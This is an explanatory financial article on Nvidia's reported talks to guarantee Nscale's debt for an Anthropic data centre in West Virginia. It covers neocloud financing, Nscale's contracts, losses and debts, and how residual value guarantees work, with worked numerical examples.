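# Nvidia's talks to guarantee Nscale's debt for its Anthropic data centre

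## What is Nvidia negotiating with Nscale, and why do AI data centres depend on debt?

Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, is negotiating to guarantee billions of dollars of debt for Nscale, a British company that builds data centres and rents out their computing power. The money would fund a 460-megawatt data centre in West Virginia that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, plans to use. The Information's *Nvidia Moves to Backstop a Cloud Provider’s $45 Billion Anthropic Project* first reported the talks on 29 October 2026, citing people with knowledge of them, and Bloomberg confirmed them the same day, citing its own source. The companies had not yet signed anything, and the terms could still change. *Huang told Nscale to ‘try less sleep’* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nscale declined to comment to Bloomberg and that Nvidia did not respond. By early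 December, no outlet had reported a signed deal.

A credit guarantee, or backstop, is a promise by a financially stronger company to pay lenders or landlords if the borrower or tenant does not. Parents do much the same when they co-sign a student's lease. The guarantor pays nothing when it signs and may never have to.

### The chip seller, the builder and the tenant

Nvidia makes the chips that would fill the data centre and owns shares in Nscale, so the guarantee would be its third tie to the project. Lenders would take the guarantee seriously because Nvidia earns so much. Its profit was about $65 billion in its third quarter alone, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026).

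Nscale, the data centre's builder and landlord, is a neocloud, a young company that borrows to buy AI chips and rents out their computing power. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also rent out computing power, but they can pay for much of it from the profits of older businesses, which neoclouds don't have. 龙 writes in *英伟达出手背书新兴云厂商*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that most neoclouds are still unproven and need much more revenue to repay what they borrowed for Nvidia's servers, and that rising interest rates are making this harder.

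Anthropic, the tenant, agreed in August 2026 to pay about $45 billion over six years for computing power from the campus (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale*). Anthropic is one of the world's largest users of AI server chips, but it buys from several suppliers. Nvidia therefore could not take for granted that the data centre would be filled with its latest generation of processors, Vera Rubin.

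### Nscale's short history

Nscale's founder, Josh Payne, dropped out of high school in industrial Australia, spent three years working underground in coal mining, and later founded Arkon Energy to mine bitcoin with cheap hydroelectric power, according to Duke's *Josh Payne (Nscale)*. Bitcoin mining and AI computing both need plenty of cheap electricity and a building that can cool racks of machines. Arkon had these at Glomfjord in northern Norway, and it spun out Nscale to run an AI cloud there. AIwire published the launch announcement, *Nscale Introduces Sustainable GPU Cloud in Collaboration with AMD*, on 2 May 2024. Forkast names Nathan Townsend as Payne's co-founder.

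Nscale's launch partner was AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips. Nscale built its service around AMD's MI300X and also offered a few Nvidia GPU models, according to Data Center Dynamics' *GPU cloud firm Nscale launches offering access to AMD GPUs*.

Within a year and a half Nscale had shifted to Nvidia's chips. In July 2025 it announced a Norwegian data centre with Aker, an energy conglomerate, and with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as the main customer. In September Nscale (2025) announced plans to build the UK's largest AI supercomputer with Microsoft, and a second British project with OpenAI and Nvidia. Nvidia (2025) announced on the same day that it and Nscale would deploy 300,000 Grace Blackwell chips worldwide. In October Nscale said it would install around 200,000 Nvidia chips for Microsoft, London South East reported.

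Nvidia became a shareholder in Nscale during this period. Bloomberg's *UK’s Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025) listed it among the investors in a funding round that Aker led in September 2025. Parameter's *Nvidia CEO invests 500m in UK startup Nscale* put the investment at £500 million and attributed it to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive.

The September round valued Nscale at around $3.1 billion. Less than six months later, on 9 March 2026, Nscale (2026) announced another $2 billion from investors, again including Nvidia, at a valuation of $14.6 billion. Eight days later, Nscale (2026) announced an agreement to buy the company behind the Monarch Compute Campus, a site of up to 2,250 acres in Mason County, West Virginia, where Anthropic's building would stand. 8090 Industries, which co-led the March funding round, was also a sponsor of the company that Nscale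 was buying.

### How a neocloud pays for a data centre

A data centre costs money for a long time before it earns any. The spending comes in stages, and different funders tend to pay for each one.

A developer first needs a site and electricity, either from the grid or from its own power plant, and both sources take a long time to secure. Monarch's selling point is a microgrid, a local power network with its own generation, which Nscale says could grow beyond 8 gigawatts. At this stage there may be no tenant or building, so a lender has little to seize if the plan fails. The owners usually have to put in their own money or other assets. Aker paid for its 9.3% stake in Nscale with cash and the plot for the Norwegian data centre, together worth $285 million.

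Next comes the shell, meaning the building with its power and cooling but without the chips. The Wallstreetcn article cites an industry estimate of about $12 billion for each gigawatt of capacity. For 460 megawatts that comes to

0.46 × $12 billion ≈ $5.5 billion,

which is how the article arrives at a guarantee of more than $5 billion. Lenders will finance a shell, since it lasts for decades and another tenant could move in. But a half-finished shell is worth much less than a finished one, and a remote building of this size has few possible tenants. A construction lender has to worry about both. This is the stage at which Nvidia's guarantee would apply, since the reported terms tie it to the value of the building.

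The chips are installed last and cost the most. They lose value quickly because Nvidia keeps releasing better ones. Lenders want to be repaid while the customer is still paying, so they base the loan's terms on the customer's contract.

In August 2026, Nscale (2026) announced about $3 billion of loans for two other sites, mainly for chips and the equipment around them: up to $1.85 billion for a campus in Ward County, Texas, and up to $1.2 billion for a site in Madison, North Carolina. They are "senior secured delayed draw term loans". A term loan runs for a fixed period. Delayed draw means that the borrower takes the money in portions as it needs it, and does not pay full interest on the rest. Senior secured lenders are first in line for repayment and have a claim on particular assets if the borrower defaults. The borrower in Texas is a company separate from Nscale, called Nscale Ward County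 Borrower SPV. An SPV, or special purpose vehicle, holds the assets and debts of one project. Its lenders can normally claim that project's chips and income but not the rest of the group's assets, so they study the project more closely than they study the parent.

Loans like these do not cover the full cost. The Texas loan supports about 275 megawatts of computing equipment, at less than $7 million per megawatt. Nscale has to raise at least $30 billion in debt and shares for Anthropic's building alone, according to 东方财富网's *Nscale被曝推迟IPO至明年 446亿美元Anthropic合同交付面临融资考验* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site Eastmoney. That is at least $65 million per megawatt. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, but the gap is far too wide for the Texas loan to be paying for all of the Texas chips, so other funding must be covering the rest.

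Some of that other money has to come from investors who accept being repaid after the lenders, because lenders want someone else to absorb the first losses. In April 2025, for example, Nscale was seeking $1.8 billion of private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks) and $900 million of preferred equity and convertible shares, according to PYMNTS's *Nscale Aims to Raise $2.7 Billion to Build AI Infrastructure*. Lenders would have supplied two dollars for every dollar from those investors. If Nscale had spent the full $2.7 billion on assets that then lost a third of their value, the investors' $900 million would have been gone, but the lenders could still, on paper, have recovered everything.

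Nscale cannot fund Anthropic's data centre with investors' money alone. The building needs about $30 billion. Nscale's three main funding rounds up to March 2026 raised $155 million, $1.1 billion and $2 billion, about $3.3 billion in all, and that money also had to fund its other projects. Selling more shares would not close the gap, because the whole company is valued at less than the building needs. Investors recently suggested a value of $16 billion to $19 billion ahead of Nscale's planned IPO (initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange), according to the Eastmoney report.

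### Why lenders look past Nscale to its tenant

Nscale's own finances would not support borrowing on this scale. *Nscale IPO filing reveals $1.02bn loss, 1,252% revenue surge* (Holloway, 2026) reported that the company's filing showed revenue of $140.6 million and a loss of $1.02 billion. By November, Nscale had $5.5 billion of debt and was telling investors that it would need more capital, according to *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt* (Dina, 2026). A lender to the West Virginia project is therefore relying on Anthropic to pay its bills. Anthropic's $45 billion contract, spread evenly over six years, is worth $7.5 billion a year, more than fifty times the revenue in the filing.

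However, Anthropic pays for working computers, and there will be none until the data centre opens. According to Nscale's filings, Anthropic can also end the contract if Nscale fails to secure the financing or to bring the site into service on time. The contract is therefore excellent security for a finished data centre but rather poor security for one under construction. Lenders want a firm contract before they commit, but Anthropic can leave if Nscale doesn't get their money. A guarantor with enough money can solve this problem, because the construction lenders can then turn to it for repayment whether or not Anthropic ever moves in.

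### What a guarantor does to the interest rate

Rating agencies such as Moody's and S&P grade debt by how likely the borrower is to repay. Debt rated from AAA down to BBB− in S&P's notation is called investment grade and is considered fairly safe. Anything lower is called "high-yield" or "junk". Many insurers and pension funds, which are among the largest lenders in the world, are allowed to hold little or no debt below investment grade. A borrower with an investment-grade rating pays less interest and can borrow from far more lenders.

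A loan can be investment grade even when the company behind it is losing money. Both of Nscale's August loans got that rating. According to the Wallstreetcn article, Nvidia's guarantee would let Nscale borrow at investment grade for the West Virginia building, which suggests that the rating would be hard to get for the construction debt without the guarantee.

A small example shows where the saving comes from. Suppose that a lender can earn 5% a year on safe bonds. It thinks a neocloud has a 6% chance of failing within the year, and that it would then get back 40 cents for each dollar lent. To do as well as it would with the safe bonds, the lender must charge a rate *r* such that

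0.94 × (1 + *r*) + 0.06 × 0.40 = 1.05.

That gives a rate of about 9.1%. If the loan has a guarantor that the lender trusts as much as the safe bonds, the lender can charge 5%, because it gets paid either way. On a $5.5 billion loan, that saves the neocloud roughly $230 million a year in interest. The percentages are illustrative, and a real lender would add something for its own uncertainty.

The guarantee transfers the risk to the guarantor rather than removing it. In the example, the most the guarantor could have to pay is the whole loan with interest. Its average loss is much smaller, about $215 million for the year, which equals the neocloud's average saving after accounting for the 6% chance of failure. A guarantor that charges no fee is in effect giving the borrower a subsidy of that size, and it will normally want something in return. When Nvidia agreed to guarantee $105 billion for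 an OpenAI campus in Ohio, OpenAI promised to use only Nvidia equipment there, Technopolis News reported.

A guarantee on the building shell would not cover most of the project's cost. If the building costs about $5.5 billion and the whole project at least $30 billion, Nscale has to find more than $24 billion elsewhere, most of it for chips. Nvidia's guarantees also don't always take effect immediately. Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, said in November that the OpenAI guarantee applies only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way. If Nvidia sets the same conditions for Nscale, the company will need to line up much of its other money before the guarantee takes effect.

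## What has Nscale promised Anthropic, and how much of the money does it have?

The contract behind the talks dates from 26 August 2026, when Aker (2026) announced that Nscale had signed a deal worth around $45 billion with an unnamed customer at its Monarch campus. Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic. Nscale's prospectus, the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before an IPO, later put the value at up to $44.6 billion.

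For that money Anthropic gets about 460 megawatts of computing power for six years, in the first of three buildings planned for the campus. Stanciuc reported that Bloomberg compared this with the electricity 345,000 American homes use at any one time. The three buildings together would reach about 1.35 gigawatts. Anthropic's building would hold Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, which start to come online in late 2027. The whole campus should open in the first half of 2028, according to 杨 (2026) in the Wallstreetcn article *AI数据中心公司Nscale公开递交美股IPO申请，英伟达持股超5%*.

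### Is the contract worth enough to pay for the building?

If Anthropic pays the full amount in equal yearly sums, Nscale receives

$44.6 billion ÷ 6 years ≈ $7.4 billion a year,

$7.4 billion ÷ 460 megawatts ≈ $16 million a year for each megawatt,

or about $97 million per megawatt over the whole contract.

Planning documents put the cost of the full campus and its power plant at about $71 billion, including $47 billion for chips, Stanciuc reported. At that cost per megawatt, $53 million, the contract appears to leave a comfortable margin. But in November Nscale still had to raise at least $30 billion for Anthropic's part of the campus, or $65 million per megawatt, which would leave a smaller margin. The figure may be higher because the first building has to cover costs that the other two will later share, such as the power plant. Chips may also have become more expensive since the planning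 documents were written.

On the higher figure, Anthropic's payments exceed the money that Nscale has to raise by $14.6 billion. Out of this Nscale has to pay for six years of fuel, staff, repairs and interest. Interest alone could take half. Suppose that Nscale borrowed the whole $30 billion at 7% and repaid a sixth of it at the end of each year. It would pay interest on $30 billion in the first year, $25 billion in the second, and so on:

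7% × ($30 + 25 + 20 + 15 + 10 + 5 billion) = $7.35 billion.

Each percentage point on the interest rate changes that total by about $1 billion. The 7% is only an illustration, and the total leaves out any interest that builds up during construction. Nscale would still own a building and a power plant after the six years, though the chips would be worth far less by then. The project can probably make money if it opens on time and runs well, but it has little room for delays or expensive debt.

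### When Anthropic can leave

Anthropic can withdraw if Nscale misses a deadline for the financing, Dina reported in October. The contract also sets milestones and strict standards for keeping the computing power running, and Anthropic may be able to end it if Nscale misses either, according to 李 in *AI数据中心“新贵”Nscale IPO*, another Wallstreetcn article.

Lenders would still carry some risk after the building opens because of the operating standards. Deutscher (2026) reported in *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal* that the campus will get all of its electricity from its own microgrid. A serious fault at the power plant could therefore interrupt Anthropic's service, and Nscale could lose the contract if the interruption lasted long enough.

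Anthropic may not want to use its right to leave. Its IPO prospectus describes extensive commitments to Nscale, according to *Anthropic letter på sløret om Nscale-avtale* (Resvoll, 2026), an article on the Norwegian technology site Digi.no. If computing power is still scarce when the deadline arrives, Anthropic would probably rather give Nscale more time than start again elsewhere. If computing power has become cheap, Anthropic could demand a lower price, or leave and rely on its other suppliers. According to Stanciuc, these include Fluidstack, with a $50 billion deal, and SpaceX, with a $45 billion deal.

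Anthropic is most likely to leave when there is too much computing power on the market, which is also when a half-built data centre in West Virginia would be hardest to sell or let to anyone else. A construction lender would therefore lose the tenant and much of the value of its collateral at the same time.

### A second contract of the same size

Nscale and Anthropic have also been negotiating a second contract, for another 460 megawatts of Vera Rubin chips in a second building at Monarch. Koopman (2026) reported on 20 October, in *Nscale eyes second $45bn deal with Anthropic after Microsoft setback*, that it would bring Anthropic's commitments to almost $90 billion. Citing Bloomberg, Koopman wrote that the companies could sign within days.

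They don't seem to have done so. When Nscale amended its prospectus on 12 November, it had contracts worth $105.8 billion. That was only $2.4 billion more than at the end of August, too small an increase to include another $45 billion.

Anthropic would also get a right of first refusal on the third building, according to Radar Digital's *Nscale and Anthropic negotiate new US$ 45 billion deal* (2026). Nscale would have to offer Anthropic that space first, but Anthropic would not have to take it.

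The talks are decent evidence that Anthropic is not trying to get out of the first contract, but they don't help with Nscale's immediate problem. If the second building costs as much as the first, Nscale would have to raise about $30 billion more. It would also depend more on one customer, with Anthropic's share of its contracts rising from 42% to about 59%.

### What is in the $103 billion backlog?

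Nscale filed its prospectus publicly on 18 September. The largest number in it is the backlog, which is revenue that customers have contracted to pay for services not yet delivered. Nscale reports one backlog total for every contract it has signed and another for only the active ones.

| Date | All contracts | Active contracts | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $38.0 billion | $0.5 billion | 1.3% |
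| 31 August 2026 | $103.4 billion | $2.6 billion | 2.5% |
| 12 November 2026 | $105.8 billion | $6.4 billion | 6.0% |

The August figures come from Radar Digital and the others from Dina. The larger total includes the active contracts, so what Nscale has yet to start delivering is a little smaller than that.

The backlog roughly doubled during August, mostly because of Anthropic's contract. The Next Web's *Nscale wants a $51bn US IPO* put it at $51 billion early that month. Another new customer, the humanoid robot developer Figure AI, agreed to rent up to 100,000 chips. Deutscher reported that Nscale is taking a stake in Figure as part of the deal. Nvidia has similarly invested in Nscale, one of its own customers.

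Microsoft accounts for about $43.8 billion of the backlog, under agreements that run until 2033, and Anthropic for $44.6 billion. Together they make up 85% of it. Relying on one or two customers is common among neoclouds. 李 cites Bloomberg estimates that Microsoft supplied about 67% of the 2025 revenue of CoreWeave, a larger neocloud, and that Microsoft and Meta supply about half of the annual revenue of Nebius, another rival. But Nscale has unusually little running. At the end of August, only about 25,000 of the 461,000 chips it counted as active or contracted were active.

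The Energy Mag's *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Touts $103 Billion Contract Book Ahead of IPO* points out that the $103 billion is commitments over several years, not sales already recorded. Nscale took in about $167 million in the third quarter of 2026, which is less than $700 million a year. Anthropic's contract alone would bring in about eleven times that annual amount.

Customers have also pulled out of several Nscale projects this year:

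- OpenAI left its joint projects with Nscale in Norway and the UK in April, according to 李. Microsoft took over the Norwegian one, and Google planned to replace OpenAI in the British one.
- Microsoft signed a letter of intent for Monarch in March and walked away during the summer. Aker's *Nscale to acquire American Intelligence and Power Corporation* put that letter at 430,000 chips. Google passed on the capacity that Anthropic later took, as did Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *AI cloud firm Nscale seeking $3.5B in pre-IPO financing* (2026).
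- Microsoft cancelled its contract for a British data centre in October.

A letter of intent usually isn't binding, so Microsoft's departure from Monarch is weaker evidence about the safety of the backlog than the cancellation in Britain is. Nscale has mostly found replacement customers quickly, which suggests real demand for its sites. But it found them in a strong market, in a year when Anthropic also signed a contract with a week-old startup. It might not find them so easily in a weaker one.

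### Losses and debts

Nscale's revenue is growing very fast from a low base. It was about $37 million in the first quarter of 2026, $104 million in the second and $167 million in the third. The nine-month total was $307.5 million, up from $21.3 million a year earlier, according to preliminary figures in the November filing.

Nscale lost $1.02 billion in the first six months of the year and $1.69 billion in the first nine, which puts its third-quarter loss at about $670 million. It lost around $4 for every $1 of revenue that quarter, down from $7 in the first half. Despite that improvement, the company is nowhere near being able to pay for a data centre out of profits.

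Some of the loss comes from paying for capacity before customers use it, as any fast-growing data centre company has to. Still, *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (Rijo, 2026), which draws on the September prospectus, puts Nscale's cost of revenue, the direct cost of providing the service, at $189.6 million for the first half. Customers paid $140.6 million, which didn't yet cover that cost, even before depreciation, the yearly loss in value of chips and buildings.

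Nscale's debt has risen even faster than its revenue. It owed $78.9 million at the end of 2025, $137.4 million at the end of June 2026 and $5.5 billion by 30 September. Most of the increase probably comes from the loans it closed in August and the notes it agreed to sell in September, which total about $5.2 billion. Because nearly all of the debt is so recent, lenders have hardly any record of Nscale making repayments on this scale.

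### The pre-IPO round

The September notes were part of a funding round meant to carry Nscale to its IPO. They are convertible, which means they are loans that investors can later exchange for shares. Investors who expect the shares to do well accept a lower interest rate in return for that option. Conversion reduces Nscale's debt, but Nscale has to repay any notes that investors don't convert. The notes are unsecured, so their holders have no claim on particular buildings or chips if Nscale fails.

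Nscale signed the agreement on 15 September. According to 杨, Nscale agreed to issue $2.1 billion of notes to investors and a further $1 billion of notes or non-voting shares to Nvidia. Nscale had not yet received Nvidia's $1 billion when it filed, and completion was due on 16 November. The Next Web put the whole round at $3.36 billion, somewhat more than the $3.1 billion in the filing.

Dina reported that Bloomberg had found a $2 billion commitment from Nvidia in the November version of the filing, more than the first version suggested. That matches The Next Web's early September report that Nscale was negotiating for about $2 billion from Nvidia and $1.5 billion of notes led by Third Point, an American investment firm. The simplest explanation for the difference between the filings is that Nvidia also took about $1 billion of the notes sold to investors. If so, outside investors put in little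 more than a third of the round.

Nvidia already owns more than 5% of Nscale, in non-voting shares, and supports about $860 million of its lease obligations, according to 李. A guarantee for the West Virginia building would be a much larger version of the help Nvidia already gives.

Nscale gets no formal right to special treatment as a chip buyer in return. It wrote in the filing that Nvidia has no obligation to "give us priority allocation, favorable pricing or early access to new products". It also warned that the newest chips could arrive late. A delay at Nvidia could make Nscale miss a milestone in the Anthropic contract even if it had raised the money and finished the building.

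### Would a lender trust Nscale to build it?

The best evidence in Nscale's favour is the investment-grade rating on each of its two August loans. Nscale announced that both ratings had stable outlooks, meaning the rating agencies did not expect to change them soon. J.P. Morgan and Goldman Sachs, which arranged the loans, are also two of the three banks leading Nscale's IPO. That gives them an interest in the company being well funded, but they don't set the ratings.

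Nscale had earlier signed a $1.4 billion loan, secured against chips, to install them at several sites in Europe. According to Data Centre Review's *Nscale reportedly targeting $3bn US IPO*, the company has separate financing for a data centre in Narvik, Norway, and a revolving facility, which works like a company credit card. So several groups of lenders have examined Nscale's projects and decided to lend.

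However, those ratings apply to loans that mainly pay for chips, not to Nscale itself. In West Virginia, the money would first have to pay for construction, and Nscale has a mixed building record.

Nscale's biggest failure so far is in Loughton, near London, where it planned to install 23,040 Nvidia chips by the first quarter of 2027. The site would start with 50 megawatts and possibly grow to 90. Nscale and Microsoft had announced the supercomputer in September 2025 as the largest in the UK. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk*, citing The Telegraph, that after repeated delays, grid officials told Nscale they could not supply enough power until the 2030s, and that Microsoft ended the agreement.

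One of Nscale's sites in Norway has had different problems: a leak in its cooling system, regulatory hurdles and a fire. The leak is worrying because Nscale builds for chips that need liquid cooling and has to meet strict standards for keeping its computers running. But a fire or a leak during construction is not extraordinary, and one troubled site doesn't establish that the next will have similar problems.

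Nscale told The Telegraph that its relationship with Microsoft remained "strong and long-term" and that the grid problem did not affect their other contracts. It said it was still committed to Loughton and was looking for other sources of power there. Wheatley wrote that the Microsoft projects in Texas, Portugal and Norway were still believed to be on track. Microsoft had also agreed in April to add more than 30,000 chips at Narvik, so it was still interested in Nscale as a supplier.

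Lenders to Monarch, in West Virginia, don't face quite the same risk as at Loughton, because Monarch does not have to wait for a grid connection, which was outside Nscale's control. But Nscale has to build the power plant instead, and it has not yet finished a construction job anywhere near that large. According to 杨, the prospectus has the campus opening in the first half of 2028, less than two years after the filing, with 2 gigawatts of power, compared with the 50 megawatts Nscale was waiting for at Loughton. Radar Digital, citing the Financial Times, reported that Monarch still had unresolved questions about permits as well as money.

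### The money still missing

Nscale had no binding financing for Anthropic's building in September, and in November it still needed at least $30 billion.

Most of what Nscale has borrowed cannot help much with the Anthropic data centre, because the August loans are for Texas and North Carolina and the $1.4 billion loan is for Europe. The money from the pre-IPO round is more flexible, since the notes are not tied to a particular building. Money from the IPO would be flexible too, as Nscale wants to use it for "general corporate purposes", including its data centres. Nscale hoped to raise up to $3 billion from the IPO, which it has since delayed. If everything goes to plan, the pre-IPO round and the IPO would total about $6.4 billion, but Nscale will need some of that for the 11 other data centres it has in development.

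The shell of Anthropic's building would cost an estimated $5.5 billion, or 18% of the $30 billion. That estimate may be too low if it has to cover the electricity supply. The planning documents leave $24 billion for everything except chips across the three buildings, and Anthropic's share, based on its building's capacity, would be about $8.2 billion.

Suppose that Nvidia's guarantee brought in the whole $5.5 billion, and that Nscale spent all $6.4 billion of its flexible money on this one building. It would still be short:

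$30 billion − $5.5 billion − $6.4 billion ≈ $18 billion.

Lenders would have to supply most of this against the chips and Anthropic's contract. The August loans give a rough idea of how much they might offer. The North Carolina loan provides up to $1.2 billion for a site of up to 40 megawatts, or about $30 million per megawatt. Nscale could borrow $13.8 billion for 460 megawatts on those terms, but only about $3 billion on the terms of the Texas loan, which provides less than $7 million per megawatt.

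## How would Nvidia's guarantee work?

Neither Nvidia nor Nscale has published any terms. The reported details come from anonymous sources who spoke to The Information and Bloomberg, and the two outlets describe the deal a little differently.

The Information described a residual value guarantee, under which Nvidia would make up the shortfall if the 460-megawatt building turned out to be worth less than an agreed sum. If Nscale missed construction payments, Nvidia would temporarily take control of the site and help sell it and find another tenant, according to Dina's summary of the report. 龙, summarising the same report, adds that Nvidia would make the missed payments itself and that the guarantee would not cover the lease or the chips.

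Bloomberg reported that Nvidia's support would help cover the campus's electricity and construction costs. The two accounts are consistent if "electricity" means the power plant. Monarch is supposed to generate all its own power, so a building there would be worth very little without the plant. But Bloomberg's wording could also include the electricity bills once the site is running, and Nvidia has previously guaranteed part of a customer's power payments in Ohio.

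Nvidia, Nscale and Anthropic have not confirmed either version. None of them had commented by the day after the talks became public, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA ведёт переговоры о кредитных гарантиях для Nscale в сделке с Anthropic* (2026).

Terms like these can change a lot before anyone signs. In July 2026, reports put Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio campus at up to $250 billion, but the deal Nvidia signed in August capped it at $105 billion. The signed guarantee covered the value of the buildings, whereas the earlier version had covered what OpenAI owed, according to Dina (2026) in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*. OpenAI had also agreed to repay anything Nvidia paid out.

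### Where "more than $5 billion" comes from

The Information's public summary of its report gives the amount only as billions of dollars. The figure of more than $5 billion is 龙's estimate, based on a shell cost of about $12 billion per gigawatt.

That is a sensible guess if Nvidia guarantees the full cost of the shell and nothing else. Other assumptions give quite different answers:

| What Nvidia might guarantee | Per gigawatt | For 460 megawatts |
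|---|---|---|
| 80% of the shell's cost | $9.6 billion | $4.4 billion |
| The shell's full cost | $12 billion | $5.5 billion |
| Everything on the campus except chips | $17.8 billion | $8.2 billion |
| The same amount per gigawatt as in Ohio | $24.7 billion | $11.4 billion |

The first row uses 80% because construction lenders usually want the owner to pay for part of a building, but that number is only an illustration. The third row uses Monarch's planning documents, which leave $24 billion for everything except chips across 1.35 gigawatts. The last row divides Nvidia's $105 billion cap in Ohio by the 4.25 gigawatts it applies to. This figure is high partly because it includes power and transmission costs. If Bloomberg is right that Nvidia would help with electricity as well as construction, $5.5 billion is probably too low.

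### The usual form of the promise

Dina compares a residual value guarantee to the arrangement behind a car lease. Suppose a leasing company buys a car and expects to sell it for $20,000 when the lease ends. If someone guarantees that value and the car sells for $16,000, the guarantor pays the $4,000 difference. If it sells for $22,000, the guarantor pays nothing.

The calculation for a data centre is the same, usually with a limit on the total:

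payment = guaranteed value − what the asset is worth, but never less than zero or more than the cap.

Someone has to establish what the asset is worth, by selling it or having it valued. The contract also has to specify the event that starts this process, because otherwise the owner could demand money whenever the market dipped.

Meta used a guarantee of this kind for Hyperion, a data centre campus in Louisiana. In October 2025 it announced a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, to develop the campus for about $27 billion. The funds took 80% of the venture and Meta kept 20%. Meta would rent the campus, but its leases would initially run for only four years, with options to extend.

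Meta's lease was for four years, but the loan would take decades to repay. To protect the lenders while remaining free to leave, Meta guaranteed the campus's value for its first 16 years of operation. If Meta left during that time and the campus was worth less than the agreed sum, Meta would pay the venture the difference, up to a cap.

It was enough for S&P to rate the venture's bonds A+, comfortably investment grade and close to Meta's own rating. Investors still wanted about 6.6% interest, roughly a percentage point more than on Meta's own long-term bonds from the same month. So Nscale could get an investment-grade rating with Nvidia's guarantee and still pay more interest than Nvidia would.

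Meta was both guarantor and tenant at Hyperion, so whether it stayed was largely its own decision. In the West Virginia project, Nvidia would be the guarantor but not the tenant, and it can't make Anthropic stay or make Nscale pay its builders on time.

### What Nvidia signed in Ohio

The standard form of Nvidia's Ohio guarantee is a more direct guide to how the company might write the Nscale contract. Nvidia (2026) attached the form to its quarterly report in August, with many of the numbers blacked out. SB Energy, a developer backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank, owns the Ohio campus, and OpenAI is the tenant.

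The form sets a guaranteed minimum value for each part of the campus. The total rises as SB Energy completes each of nine construction phases, and the amount for each phase should then fall over its 20-year lease. The decline makes sense because lenders need less protection as the owner collects rent and the building ages.

The process starts if OpenAI's leasing company becomes insolvent, or if it stops paying and the landlord intends to end the lease. The landlord must notify Nvidia, which then has a fixed period to check that the conditions are met, while covering certain costs. Before that period runs out, Nvidia can choose what to do next:

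- take over the lease, or name another company to take it over
- have the landlord look for a new tenant
- have the landlord put the property up for sale
- let the lease end
- put off the decision for up to a year, while continuing to cover certain costs.

According to Dina, SB Energy first has to try to lease the site again at the same price and, if that fails, to sell it. Nvidia pays only any remaining shortfall. Nvidia blacked out the formula, but the definitions around it include a discount rate, which converts future payments into today's money, and the proceeds of a sale after costs.

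The landlord also has to pursue OpenAI's parent company and any insurance at the same time as it pursues Nvidia. Whatever it collects from the parent company or insurance reduces Nvidia's maximum payment by the same amount.

The cap covers all the Ohio guarantees together. In a filing quoted by Universal Asset Owners (2026), Nvidia wrote that its obligation is "cumulatively capped at $105 billion". If Nvidia paid $20 billion for one group of buildings, it could owe at most $85 billion for the rest. Any loss above the cap would fall on the owner and its lenders.

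### Why the Nscale guarantee would be riskier

If The Information's description is right, Nvidia would be taking on the risk that the West Virginia building is never finished, a risk it mostly avoided in Ohio.

In Ohio, each guarantee generally takes effect when its lease begins, and Nvidia owes nothing for a loss of value until the building is ready for service. Fortune (2026) also says the guarantee covers the value of parts of the completed infrastructure. Nvidia expects the first phase to be complete in its 2029 fiscal year, which starts in early 2028. The form defines a termination payment for the period before a building is ready, but the amount is blacked out, so it's hard to tell how much protection the payment offers. SB Energy and its lenders appear to bear most of the construction risk.

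Under its reported promise to Nscale, Nvidia would step in if Nscale missed a payment during construction. This would mainly protect Nscale's lenders and builders in West Virginia, where Nscale is the landlord. SB Energy's arrangement instead protects the landlord in case its tenant, OpenAI, stops paying.

This suits Nscale's problem rather well, because Anthropic's contract is poor security until the data centre opens.

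Covering missed payments would also make the debt easier to rate. Rating agencies generally give debt its guarantor's rating only if the guarantor must pay in full and on time. A pure residual value guarantee may not meet that test, because selling a data centre could take a year and the next interest payment could be due in a month. If Nvidia made the payments while it looked for a buyer, lenders would still be paid on time.

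Nvidia's obligations are much less clear if Anthropic leaves after the building opens. A guarantee that covered only construction payments would have ended by then, but one that covered the building's value for ten or twenty years could still cost Nvidia a lot of money. The Information's report, at least as Dina and 龙 summarise it, is compatible with both.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose lenders provide $5 billion for the shell, and Nvidia guarantees a value of $5 billion with a cap of $4 billion. Nscale finishes the building but defaults before repaying any of the loan. Nvidia takes over the site and finds a buyer.

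| Sale price after costs | Shortfall | Nvidia pays | Lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.5 billion | None | Nothing | Nothing |
| $3.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion | Nothing |
| $0.5 billion | $4.5 billion | $4 billion | $0.5 billion |

If the resale goes well, Nvidia's guarantee costs it nothing in the end, though it may have to pay some cash before the sale. If the loan charges 7% and the sale takes a year, Nvidia would have to pay $350 million of interest on Nscale's behalf. The $500 million left after repaying the lenders would cover that, provided the contract puts Nvidia next in line for the money.

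In the bad resale, at $3.5 billion, Nvidia pays $1.5 billion and the lenders recover everything. The cap limits Nvidia's payment only in the last row, which might describe a building that no AI company wants and that a buyer values mainly for its land and electrical equipment.

Suppose instead that Nscale defaults halfway through construction, when it has borrowed and spent $3 billion and needs another $2 billion to finish the shell. The half-finished shell might sell for only $1 billion. If Nvidia sold it immediately, it would have to pay the lenders the remaining $2 billion of debt.

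Nvidia could instead spend $2 billion to finish the shell and then sell it for, say, $4.5 billion. The lenders would take $3 billion of that and Nvidia would get $1.5 billion, leaving it with a loss of $500 million. If Nvidia could only pay out cash under the guarantee, it would put in the same $2 billion at first but lose all of it. That is probably why the reported terms have Nvidia taking over the site.

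Finishing the building is risky, though. If it cost $1.5 billion more than planned, Nvidia would lose $2 billion, the same as if it had sold at the start. With any larger overrun, it would lose more by finishing than by selling at the start.

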